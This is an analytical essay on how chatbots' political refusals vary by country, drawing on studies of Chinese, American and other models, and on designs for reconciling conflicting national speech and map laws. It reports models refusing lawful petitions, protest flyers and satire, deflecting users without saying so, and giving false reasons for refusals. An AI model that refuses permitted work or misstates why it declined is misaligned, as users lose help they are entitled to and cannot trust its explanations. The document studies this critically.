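These findings are compatible because the two teams asked for different things. Pan and Xu mostly asked for facts about Chinese politics, while the political requests in this comparison were for help with things like rigging elections or persecuting a minority. A developer in any country might train a model to refuse such requests, so a high refusal rate on them isn't a sign of censorship.

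Models from different countries also differ in what they say when they do answer. Maarten Buyl and colleagues had models describe prominent political figures in the six official languages of the UN, then analysed the moral judgments in the descriptions. The judgments varied with both the developer's region and the language. American models also differed from each other, especially on progressive values, so the developer's country can't be the whole explanation. Company choices and training data probably both contribute, and a user can't tell from a flattering description of a politician which one is responsible.

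Lijffijt, De Bie and others (2025) tested what 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia leave out about political figures. They found some refusals or omissions in models from all three groups, mostly tailored to the developer's home audience. This suggests that a developer's nationality matters most when the question concerns its own country's politics.

### The same petition in two countries

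The Chinese model Kimi offered a practical framework when asked to help organise a lawful petition in a Canadian city. After Liu and colleagues changed the city names to Chinese ones, Kimi declined to give the same help and directed the user to official channels.

This was part of an experiment with 72 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity. Each request came in three versions, set in China, in a foreign democracy or in an invented place, which made 216 prompts in all. Only the names of the cities and the government changed, so a model's general caution can't explain a difference between the versions. Besides the eight Chinese and American models, the researchers tested two small models that anyone can download, Llama and Qwen. The models refused these shares of the English requests:

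| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small downloadable models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Moving a request from a foreign democracy to China made the Chinese models 62 percentage points more likely to refuse it. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, give a similar example, in which an earlier Qwen model refused a question sensitive in China but answered one sensitive in France.

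The American models also treated China differently, even though their makers don't have to follow Chinese content rules to serve users elsewhere. The models may have learned from their training data that political activity in China is dangerous, or their makers may have trained them to be careful about it. The experiment shows that the country's name changed the answer, but not why.

Liu and colleagues also varied the activity, with half the requests for help expressing a political opinion and half for help organising other people. The Chinese models refused 32.6% of the requests about expressing an opinion and 59.7% of those about organising, a difference of 27 points. Whether the user supported or criticised the government made a smaller difference of 15 points. Even when the user wanted to organise people in support of the government, the Chinese models refused 53.7% of the time.

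This pattern resembles Chinese censorship of social media. Earlier research found that censors often leave harsh criticism online but remove posts that could lead to collective action. The resemblance is some evidence that the state's priorities shaped the models, through law or through companies' caution about the law.

The models are also stricter than those censors in one respect, refusing 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. When the researchers asked the four Chinese models only to classify the requests, three completed the task and correctly labelled 95.2% of the purely critical ones as not organising anyone. So they could distinguish criticism from organising but often refused the criticism anyway. A company that faces penalties for allowing too much may find it safer to block both.

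When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models still refused requests to organise people more often, by 29 points. But the gap between China and a foreign democracy shrank from 62 points to about 20, partly because the models more often deflected requests, for example by pointing to official channels, instead of openly refusing. They deflected in 23% of their Chinese answers but only 2% of their English ones. Counting deflections as refusals widened the gap again, though it was still smaller than in English. A user who is politely pointed to official channels may not realise that the model has declined to help.

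### A protest flyer in Brisbane

Meta's Oversight Board tested whether a country's speech laws affect what models will write for people elsewhere. In March 2026, its researchers sent English requests from Australia to ten models. They asked for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five generally don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US).

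On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of requests about the permissive ones. After the researchers allowed for differences among models and countries, the odds of a refusal were almost nine times higher for the restrictive countries. With only ten places in the study, that estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about three to 27. The models also differed a great deal:

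| Model | Refused, restrictive countries | Refused, permissive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 35% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Two Google models behaved in opposite ways, so a single company policy can't easily explain the results. GPT-5.2 refused fairly often but treated both groups of countries about the same, which suggests that it tends to refuse to write political attacks regardless of the country.

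The models sometimes mentioned the law when they refused. Gemini 3 Pro replied that it couldn't violate Thailand's *lèse-majesté* laws, although the request came from Australia. But foreign law only partly explains the results. Turkey enforces its law against insulting the president, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every requested flyer that criticized Erdoğan by name. Taiwan protects political criticism, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% of requests about the other four permissive places. These models seem to have learned that some countries are sensitive topics without learning what the laws there forbid.

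The Board says it can't determine the cause, but thinks training data, later training and company policy may all contribute. A company would have little obvious reason to choose this pattern, so most of it seems more likely to be accidental than deliberate.

Concern for the user's safety may also play a part. When models advised against joining a protest in a restrictive country, 57% of their reasoning mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive countries. That concern makes sense for a user in Riyadh but much less for one in Brisbane, and the models could not reliably tell where the user was.

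The reasons models gave users were often misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to write a flyer against Erdoğan on the ground that it didn't target world leaders, "regardless of country". It then wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. A user who saw only the refusal would have thought the model applied this rule to all world leaders.

Companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that Meta declined to comment on the findings and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google didn't respond.

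## Should a model follow one standard, local variants, or a common core?

Gemini 3 Pro once mistakenly refused a request from Australia because of Thailand's *lèse-majesté* laws. A developer could make this a deliberate policy by having its model obey every country's laws in every conversation. The policy would be easy to explain and would keep the company out of court, but it works only if the laws are compatible.

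### When can one answer be legal everywhere?

Think of an answer as a set of items, such as a claim, a joke or a line on a map. Let *A* be the items in the answer, *R* everything that at least one country requires, and *F* everything that at least one country forbids. The answer is legal everywhere if

$$R\subseteq A\quad\text{and}\quad A\cap F=\varnothing$$

An answer that is legal in every country must contain everything any country requires and nothing any country forbids. No such answer exists if one country requires what another forbids.

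Some national requirements are harmless to apply everywhere. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and a model could add them in every country because other countries have little reason to forbid them. Most speech laws only prohibit certain content, so a model can usually comply by refusing to produce it.

A post denying the Holocaust is a case of this kind. Germany and Russia forbid such posts, the United States permits them, and no country requires anyone to write one. A model that refuses to write them anywhere breaks no law, but it withholds something legal in some countries. A careless refusal could also affect a novelist who needs dialogue for a bigoted character, or a teacher who wants a sample post for pupils to critique. German law makes exceptions for art and teaching, so the model could be stricter than the law there.

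### A border with two compulsory maps

India governs Arunachal Pradesh and China controls Aksai Chin, but each country claims both areas. In August 2023, China published a national map that included both, and India rejected the claims as baseless, according to DW's *China provokes India with a new official map* (2023). China's foreign ministry replied that the map was a "normal exercise of sovereignty in accordance with the law", Outlook India reported.

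Both countries make their own version compulsory. Under the Parliament of India's *Criminal Law Amendment Act, 1961*, anyone who publishes a map of India that departs from the official survey maps faces up to six months in prison, a fine or both. Only the government can start a case. Parliament added this offence in 1990. During the debate in the upper house (Rajya Sabha, 1989), the lawyer Ram Jethmalani warned that the offence required no guilty intent, so the government could prosecute people for innocent errors.

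China's map regulations, the State Council's *地图管理条例* (2015), apply to maps made public in China. Any map that includes the national border, even a world map, must show China's full territory and follow an official specimen. Fines run up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), or twice that for online map services that use unapproved maps. Under the National People's Congress's *Surveying and Mapping Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), the foreign ministry and the mapping authority draft the specimen together, so a publisher can't defend a different line as more accurate.

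A single border line can't match both countries' official maps, and a dotted line marked "disputed" would match neither. A model could comply with both laws by refusing to draw the border, since neither country requires a chatbot to produce maps. But it would also have to refuse to draw world maps, so a pupil in Kenya couldn't get one for her geography homework.

Showing each country its own map avoids most of the conflict, because each law applies mainly within its own country. This works less well for a Chinese company, because the State Council also forbids exporting maps that break its rules, and online map services cannot legally store forbidden content in the databases they use. It is unclear whether a chatbot counts as a map service, or whether a map in a private chat counts as published.

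India continues to press the issue. In September 2026 it insisted that a UN-backed world map, meant to show Africa's true size, depict Jammu and Kashmir and Ladakh as Indian (Hindustan Times, *UN-backed world map must depict J&K, Ladakh accurately*). India considers Aksai Chin part of Ladakh. The next month its broadcasting ministry advised private television channels to be careful with AI and to use authentic maps of India (Sultan, *MIB cautions TV channels on AI use*, 2026).

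### How the strictest law spreads

A company could have its model follow the prohibitions of every country it serves and refuse wherever two laws conflict. Any of these countries could then add to the list of forbidden items, but none could remove an item that another still forbids. Irish users of such a model would have gained nothing when Ireland abolished its blasphemy offence, because Pakistan still has one.

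The combined list is also stricter than any single country's. Each of the six requests in the earlier comparison of speech laws is clearly illegal in at least one of the six jurisdictions, but no jurisdiction clearly bans all of them. A model that obeyed the laws of all six jurisdictions would refuse every request, including the joke because of Thai law and the leaflet for gay teenagers because of Russian law.

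A policy of following the strictest national rule everywhere does not rely on agreement among legal systems, since only one country needs to accept a rule for it to apply to everyone. It also gives the most influence to the governments that ban the most. If one parliament banned satire, the model would stop helping satirists everywhere, including in countries that protect it.

A developer can avoid this problem by choosing one standard on its merits and not offering the model in countries where that standard is illegal. The standard then depends on the developer's own judgment, and people in those countries cannot use the model.

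### The case for letting countries differ

Germans elected the parliament that banned Holocaust denial, their constitutional court has reviewed the ban, and they can vote to change it, but they have no vote at OpenAI. If an American company's chatbot wrote denial posts for users in Germany, it would undermine a decision that Germans had made. This argument for following local law is weaker in less democratic countries. Thais, for instance, can't easily change the law on insulting the king by voting.

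Culture is another reason for variation. Larsen and Dignum, in *AI value alignment*, argue that developers should tailor AI to its cultural, legal and social context. Their example is credit scoring. Some societies judge creditworthiness partly by community trust and social standing, while others consider only how a person has handled money. A model with no local version has to use one of these views, so it isn't neutral between them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* makes a similar point about chatbots.

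A local custom can be unfair. If a village distrusts a family because of its religion, a model that uses community trust to decide on loans will turn that family down. Larsen and Dignum recommend audits to catch this kind of discrimination. They also want red lines that apply everywhere, such as a ban on AI impersonating humans, so their position is closer to a common core than to unlimited variation.

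The European Court of Human Rights dealt with a similar problem in *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976). An English court had convicted the publisher Richard Handyside in 1971 over *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish handbook for teenagers that included frank advice on sex. The book circulated freely in most of the other countries bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, but the European Court found that the conviction hadn't violated his freedom of expression. It saw no uniform European view of morals, and it thought national authorities were better placed than international judges to decide what their societies needed. It therefore left them some discretion, which it called a margin of appreciation.

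The Court limited that margin by keeping the final say on whether a restriction had a legitimate aim and was necessary. It also held that freedom of expression protects even ideas that "offend, shock or disturb", and that the Convention never requires a country to restrict speech just because it allows the restriction. The book could stay on sale in Denmark whatever the English courts decided, so the judgment doesn't support applying the strictest country's law everywhere.

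The leeway that the European Court of Human Rights gives governments, called the margin of appreciation, supports local variants only up to a point. A government has this leeway because an outside court can overrule it, and no such court reviews what a ministry privately asks of an AI company. In later cases, the Court left governments much less room to restrict political speech than to protect morals.

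Local morals change too. EachOther's *The Little Red Schoolbook* reports that an uncensored edition of the book finally came out in Britain in 2014. A company that adds a local rule to a model should give it an expiry date, or the rule may outlast the attitudes behind it.

### When following the law does harm

The United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights cover what companies should do when local law conflicts with human rights. They are the most widely accepted standard on the subject, though not a binding treaty. Under Principle 23, companies should obey the law and respect human rights wherever they operate. If local law makes that impossible, a company should still respect rights "to the greatest extent possible in the circumstances" and be able to show what it did. It should also treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as seriously as the risk of breaking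 the law.

When companies can't deal with every harm at once, Principle 24 gives priority to those that are most severe or that delay would make impossible to repair. An AI company should therefore worry much more about helping the police find a king's critics than about withholding a joke, since a model can still tell the joke if the law changes, but a critic can't get back ten years spent in prison.

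A company also can't escape responsibility by letting a government write the local rules. Under Principle 13, which Shift's *Pillar 2* reproduces, companies should try to prevent harm linked to their products through business relationships, even if they didn't contribute to it. The principle covers omissions as well as actions. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether a march tomorrow will be safe, and the local version leaves out that police shot at the last one. The company may have obeyed the law, but she could get hurt as a result, and she had no way to tell something was missing.

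The British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL) lists several responses to conflicting laws. If Thailand ordered a company to stop its chatbot from joking about the king, the company could look for a milder way to comply, such as withholding the jokes and telling users so, rather than having the chatbot praise him. It could also challenge the order in court, delay complying for as long as it could, engage in what BIICL calls "responsible non-compliance", or leave the country. Leaving would end the company's part in the censorship, but Thai users would also lose a model they rely on for schoolwork and medical questions.

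### An agent in four countries

A chatbot's answer mainly affects the person who reads it, while an agent that searches databases and sends emails can affect people who have never used it. Kolt and colleagues discuss, for example, an AI system told to work out from public information who runs an anonymous social media account. Suppose an official in Bangkok gives an agent this task because the account mocks the Thai king. The person who runs the account lives in Berlin, where the jokes are legal. The agent runs on servers in Ireland, and its developer is in California.

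| Whose location decides | Applicable law | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Thai | The law against insulting the king follows the author to Germany |
| The person affected | German | The agent may not know where the author lives until it has finished the search, and the king might say he is affected too |
| The servers | Irish | The company can change the applicable law by moving the work to another data centre |
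| The developer | Californian | One American state's law applies to users all over the world |

Kolt and colleagues also list the deployer, the organisation that sets up the agent for its users. They ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose which law applies. This user would pick Thai law. A contract could name the applicable law in advance, but the author in Berlin would not have signed it.

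One proposal is to give agents an up-to-date database of each country's rules and instructions for working out which rules apply, then test whether the agents identify the right ones. These tests are needed because chatbots often guess the country from the user's language. But even with everyone's correct location, an agent would face conflicting laws.

For actions aimed at a particular person, the law where that person lives seems the best default, because it protects people who never agreed to deal with the agent. But the agent can't apply that law if it doesn't yet know where the person lives. A fixed rule against unmasking a government's critics would work better in that case, because the agent could apply it before starting to search for the person's identity.

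### Laws a model shouldn't help enforce

The official in Bangkok could object that the agent has no right to obstruct a valid law. Kolt and colleagues would have a model refuse to carry out the worst laws, such as laws supporting slavery, but they leave less extreme cases open.

Letting a model choose among laws could erode the rule of law. Two officials might make the same request and get different results because one phrased it better. Kolt and colleagues note that prosecutors and judges already have some discretion of this kind. But a prosecutor answers to superiors or voters, and a judge gives reasons that a higher court can review, while a model's choice in a private chat usually gets no review.

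Tying the model to international human rights would limit its choice but not remove it, because someone still has to interpret the treaties. The objection is much weaker against a short, published list of things the model won't help any government do, because the developer makes that choice in advance and it is the same for everyone. Refusing to help also leaves the law in force, so the official can still assign a detective to the case.

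Too much obedience is also dangerous. Kolt and colleagues describe the "resistibility" of law as a feature, and they think AI systems that never resisted or contested the law could cause even harder problems. Governments have always needed clerks, police officers and soldiers to carry out unjust laws, and some of those people have refused. An AI system that obeyed every law could do their work without refusing.

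### A common core as a procedure

OpenAI's localization policy is the nearest published example of a common core with local additions, but it doesn't require a law to be reasonable before ChatGPT follows it. A stricter procedure could work like this:

1. The developer publishes the rules that no country can change. They would cover the most severe and irreversible harms, such as helping to persecute people. They would also forbid the model to make false statements or hide omissions.
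2. Anyone who wants a legal restriction added for one country identifies a specific public law or court order. A minister's phone call isn't enough.
3. Reviewers check that the law passes the three-part test for limits on expression.
4. The developer limits the change to that country and to what the law covers, and sets a date for reviewing it.
5. The model tells users when it has left something out and why. It labels anything the government has required it to add.

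Germany's ban on Holocaust denial would probably pass the test as European judges apply it, although the UN Committee might disagree. Thailand's law on insulting the king would almost certainly fail because its penalties are so severe. Changes that no law requires, such as Estonia's teaching style, wouldn't need to pass the test, but they would still have to stay within the fixed rules.

The developer has to write the core because it trains the model. It shouldn't be the only judge of local changes, because it earns money from the countries that ask for them. The United Nations similarly says that a company can't legitimately be the subject of a complaint and also decide the outcome alone. An independent panel that includes people from the country concerned could review each change and hear complaints from users. It would need the power, which Meta's Oversight Board lacks, to reject general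 rules that fail the test.

The hardest case is a binding law that fails the test. The company then has to choose among the responses that BIICL lists. If leaving would hurt users more than staying, it could openly withhold the answer for a limited time while it contests the law, which seems consistent with Principle 23. In Thailand, the model might withhold the joke and say why. It would never help find the person who told the joke, even if refusing forced the company to leave.

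### Four requests, three designs

The table compares how the designs would handle four requests. The single standard here is one that the developer has chosen on its merits.

| Request | One standard | Local variants | Common core with local additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A post denying the Holocaust | Refuse everywhere | Write it in the United States, refuse in Germany | Refuse in Germany and cite the law; elsewhere, follow the developer's published default |
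| A map of the border between India and China | Show both claims everywhere, which breaks both countries' map laws | Show each country its official map | Show each country its official map, label it as the government's version and describe the other claim |
| A 15-year-old in Russia asks if it is normal to be gay | Say yes, as in every other country | Say whatever the Russian authorities will accept | Say yes if possible; at worst, withhold the answer openly, but never call being gay an illness |
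| An official in Bangkok asks an agent to unmask someone who mocks the king | Refuse everywhere | Help if Thai law allows the search | Refuse everywhere |

The common core gives the best result for the map, but the note about the other country's claim could cause legal trouble. India's 1961 act also punishes questioning the country's frontiers in a way that harms its security with up to three years in prison. A neutral note probably wouldn't break this law, but a nervous company might want to leave it out. Under the fixed rule against hidden omissions, the model would then have to say that something was missing or provide no map.

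The Russian law would fail the three-part test, since the UN Committee has already ruled against a regional version of that law. The company would therefore have to contest the law or risk penalties, and it might have to leave. A developer that used local variants could avoid this by giving the teenager the answer the government wants.

### Objections and replies

Most people who live under a single standard had no say in it. Users in Estonia and the UAE would both get a California company's judgments about satire, religion and sex. Defenders of a single standard can reply that a company is less able to meet a censor's demands if it has no means of changing its model for one government. Once it has built a version for Thailand, Turkey can ask for one too. This is a real advantage, but a government can still block the model and leave its citizens with a domestic one under state control.

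Local variants are open to the opposite complaint, because this design has no rule that lets a developer give Estonian students a better tutor but forbids using the same methods to give a king a better propagandist. Its defenders can say that the realistic alternative is often no foreign model at all, and that a Thai student loses more from having no help with chemistry than from having a model that won't joke about the king. That is a good defence of openly withholding some answers, but not of lying about the king's critics, because a student who has learned to trust the model on chemistry may well trust it on politics.

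Under a common core, a company and its panel judge national laws, though nobody elected them. An Indian lawmaker could fairly ask why they should decide whether an Indian statute is proportionate. But the company can't avoid judging such laws under the other designs either. Under a single standard, it disregards any law that conflicts with its own rules, and under local variants, it may accept whatever a government demands. The common core's procedure at least requires the company to give reasons that people in India can challenge.

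The core is also easier to evade than it looks, because a model can mislead people without saying anything false. Suppose the Russian version answers the 15-year-old by accurately describing the propaganda law and its penalties, then adds that the law limits what the model can say. Every sentence is true and the model has disclosed the omission, but the teenager may still conclude that something is wrong with him. To catch this, outside testers would have to ask every local version the same questions and check what users believe after reading the answers.
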